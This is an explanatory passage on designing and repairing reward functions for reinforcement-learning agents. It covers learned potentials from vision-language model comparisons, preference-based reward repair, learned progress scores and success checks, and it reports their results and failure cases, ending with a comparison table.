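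A short trial can also pick the wrong function. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compared the results. While the agent was weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a dense starter reward. Later, a reward closer to the true task won consistently. On a sparse robot manipulation task, switching from the dense reward to the closer reward after a short warm-up gave a final success rate of 16%, compared with 2% for using the closer reward throughout. Doubling the warm-up gave 9%. No single schedule suited every set of candidates written by language models, so the schedule is another setting for the designer to tune.

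### Potentials learned from pictures

A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as text, so it can compare two camera images and pick the one that shows more progress. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used such comparisons to replace the handwritten potential. The designer supplies a success reward and a short description of the goal. During training, a small vision-language model compares random pairs of images from the agent's attempts, and a network learns a score u for each image so that

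P(model prefers image 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(u₂ − u₁))

fits the answers. The potential is 0.9 / (1 + exp(−u)), or zero in a final state. It stays below the success reward of 1 so that ending an episode in success always earns something. From a potential of 0.85, for example, success still adds 0.15.

Because potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, wrong answers should slow training without making the agent prefer a worse policy. The researchers tested this on four tasks from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. They judged agents by the discounted success reward, averaged over five runs.

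The learned potential beat the success-only reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on two. On button-press, it also beat Meta-World's human-designed dense reward, which can favour policies that are worse at the task. The human-designed reward did better at opening drawers and doors. It used exact object positions, which a camera image doesn't provide.

Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the network's score directly to the success reward, without converting it into a potential. This worked about as well as the potential-based version on two tasks but hindered agents on three others, where errors in the comparisons created the wrong incentives.

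Those judgements were often wrong. The vision-language models were right 75.3% of the time on the microwave task and 59.4% on button-press, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. They did no better than chance on the drawer and door tasks. On the Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

The researchers isolated the effect of accuracy by replacing the model with a program that gave a fixed share of correct answers. On the door task, agents learned faster with more accurate answers, and mostly wrong answers slowed them at first. Yet even agents guided by entirely wrong answers eventually did better than those with a success-only reward. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra exploration of any kind rather than from the model's understanding of the pictures.

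### Repairing a handwritten reward

None of these methods helps much if the measure of success is itself wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's formula and learns a correction from people's preferences:

repaired reward = handwritten reward + correction

The correction to the hand-designed reward starts at zero. An agent trains on the current reward, and people compare its attempts with those of a reference policy. A network updates the correction to fit their choices, and the cycle repeats. Unlike inverse reward design, this method is meant for rewards that fail even in their original setting.

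Suppose the handwritten reward gives 10 to an attempt in which self-driving cars block a highway's on-ramp, and 6 to ordinary driving. A person prefers the ordinary driving. To reverse the order, the correction could add more than 4 to the ordinary attempt or subtract more than 4 from the blocked one. The training loss has three parts that settle this choice:

- The first part rewards agreement with people's preferences.
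- Where the handwritten reward already ranks a pair correctly, the second keeps the correction to both attempts small.
- Where the ranking is wrong, the third keeps the correction to the *preferred* attempt small, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the bad one.

This method suits rewards that score some unwanted behaviour too highly. The researchers gradually reduce the second and third parts during training, in case the hand-designed reward has other faults.

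They tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and tomato watering, the same kinds of tasks Laidlaw and colleagues used. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward entirely from preferences, on all four tasks. After just two corrections, it led on every task except traffic, where it tied. It also ended up outperforming the reference policy, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy was random. With an ordinary preference loss instead of the three-part one, agents did worse and their performance fluctuated more.

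These results come from three runs per task, in which simulated judges used the true reward to choose between episodes, with some random errors. Choosing would be harder for a real person, since the method compares whole episodes and an insulin episode has 5,760 steps. When the researchers trained agents for longer on the final repaired rewards, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task.

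### Learned progress scores

Another approach is to train a model to score a robot's progress from video, which removes the need to write a distance formula. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, trained a vision-language model to give each camera frame a score between 0 and 1. Most robot datasets contain only successes, so the researchers also caused failures in a simulator. They switched off collision avoidance, made the gripper close on empty air, or twisted the arm until it dropped the object. In these examples, the target score rises until the mistake and then falls.

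The model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model tested. When failed attempts were removed from its training data, the error rose to 0.131. On real robot footage, the error was 0.259, so a half-finished task could easily score as three-quarters done.

For training on a real robot, Fang and colleagues set the reward at each decision to the progress score minus 1, and removed the deduction once the robot completed the task. Hovering near success then earns at most 0, so the robot can't accumulate reward by waiting. But if the model wrongly gives a failed state a score of 1, the robot can stay there without penalty. With this reward, the success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so chance could account for both differences.

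Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, show how progress scores can mislead an agent. They rewarded a robot for resembling a generated video of the task done correctly. Used alone, this reward could be high for attempts that copied the arm movements in the video but didn't complete the task, such as closing a tap. In tests on a real arm, an existing progress model was also poor at distinguishing near-successes from successes, and people had to keep helping the robot.

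One method adds a separate success check. After a promising episode, the program picks the frame that looks most like success and asks a vision-language model whether the robot has finished the task. If the answer is yes, the program adds 10 to the reward at every step. Agents trained with this check outperformed agents trained with five existing reward models on 12 Meta-World tasks.

However, the check can miss successes. In a tap-closing test, the model judged every image correctly when the arm's position was close to the one in the example, but recognised only 20% of the successes when the position was different. A robot that finds an unusual but effective method may therefore get no credit for it.

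The bonus also needs tuning. Unlike correctness gating, this method rewards resemblance even when the attempt fails, so the two rewards compete. Liu and colleagues tried bonuses of 1, 10 and 50 on two tasks. A bonus of 1 led to poor learning on the first task and slow learning on the second, while a bonus of 50 worked well on the first and badly on the second.

The table compares the methods by the faults of handwritten rewards that they address.

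| Method | Flat reward | Repeated tuning | Loops and dead ends | Wrong measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled goals | Yes, if attempts reach varied points | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Reward from past successes | Only after some successes | Partly | Yes, without randomness | No |
| Reward written by a language model | On some tasks | Automates it | Partly | No |
| Potential learned from pictures | Partly | Mostly | Protects the best policy | No |
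| Repair from preferences | Not directly | Partly | If people see and reject them | Yes, if people can judge the attempts |
| Progress score with a success check | Yes | No | Partly | Only as well as the check |
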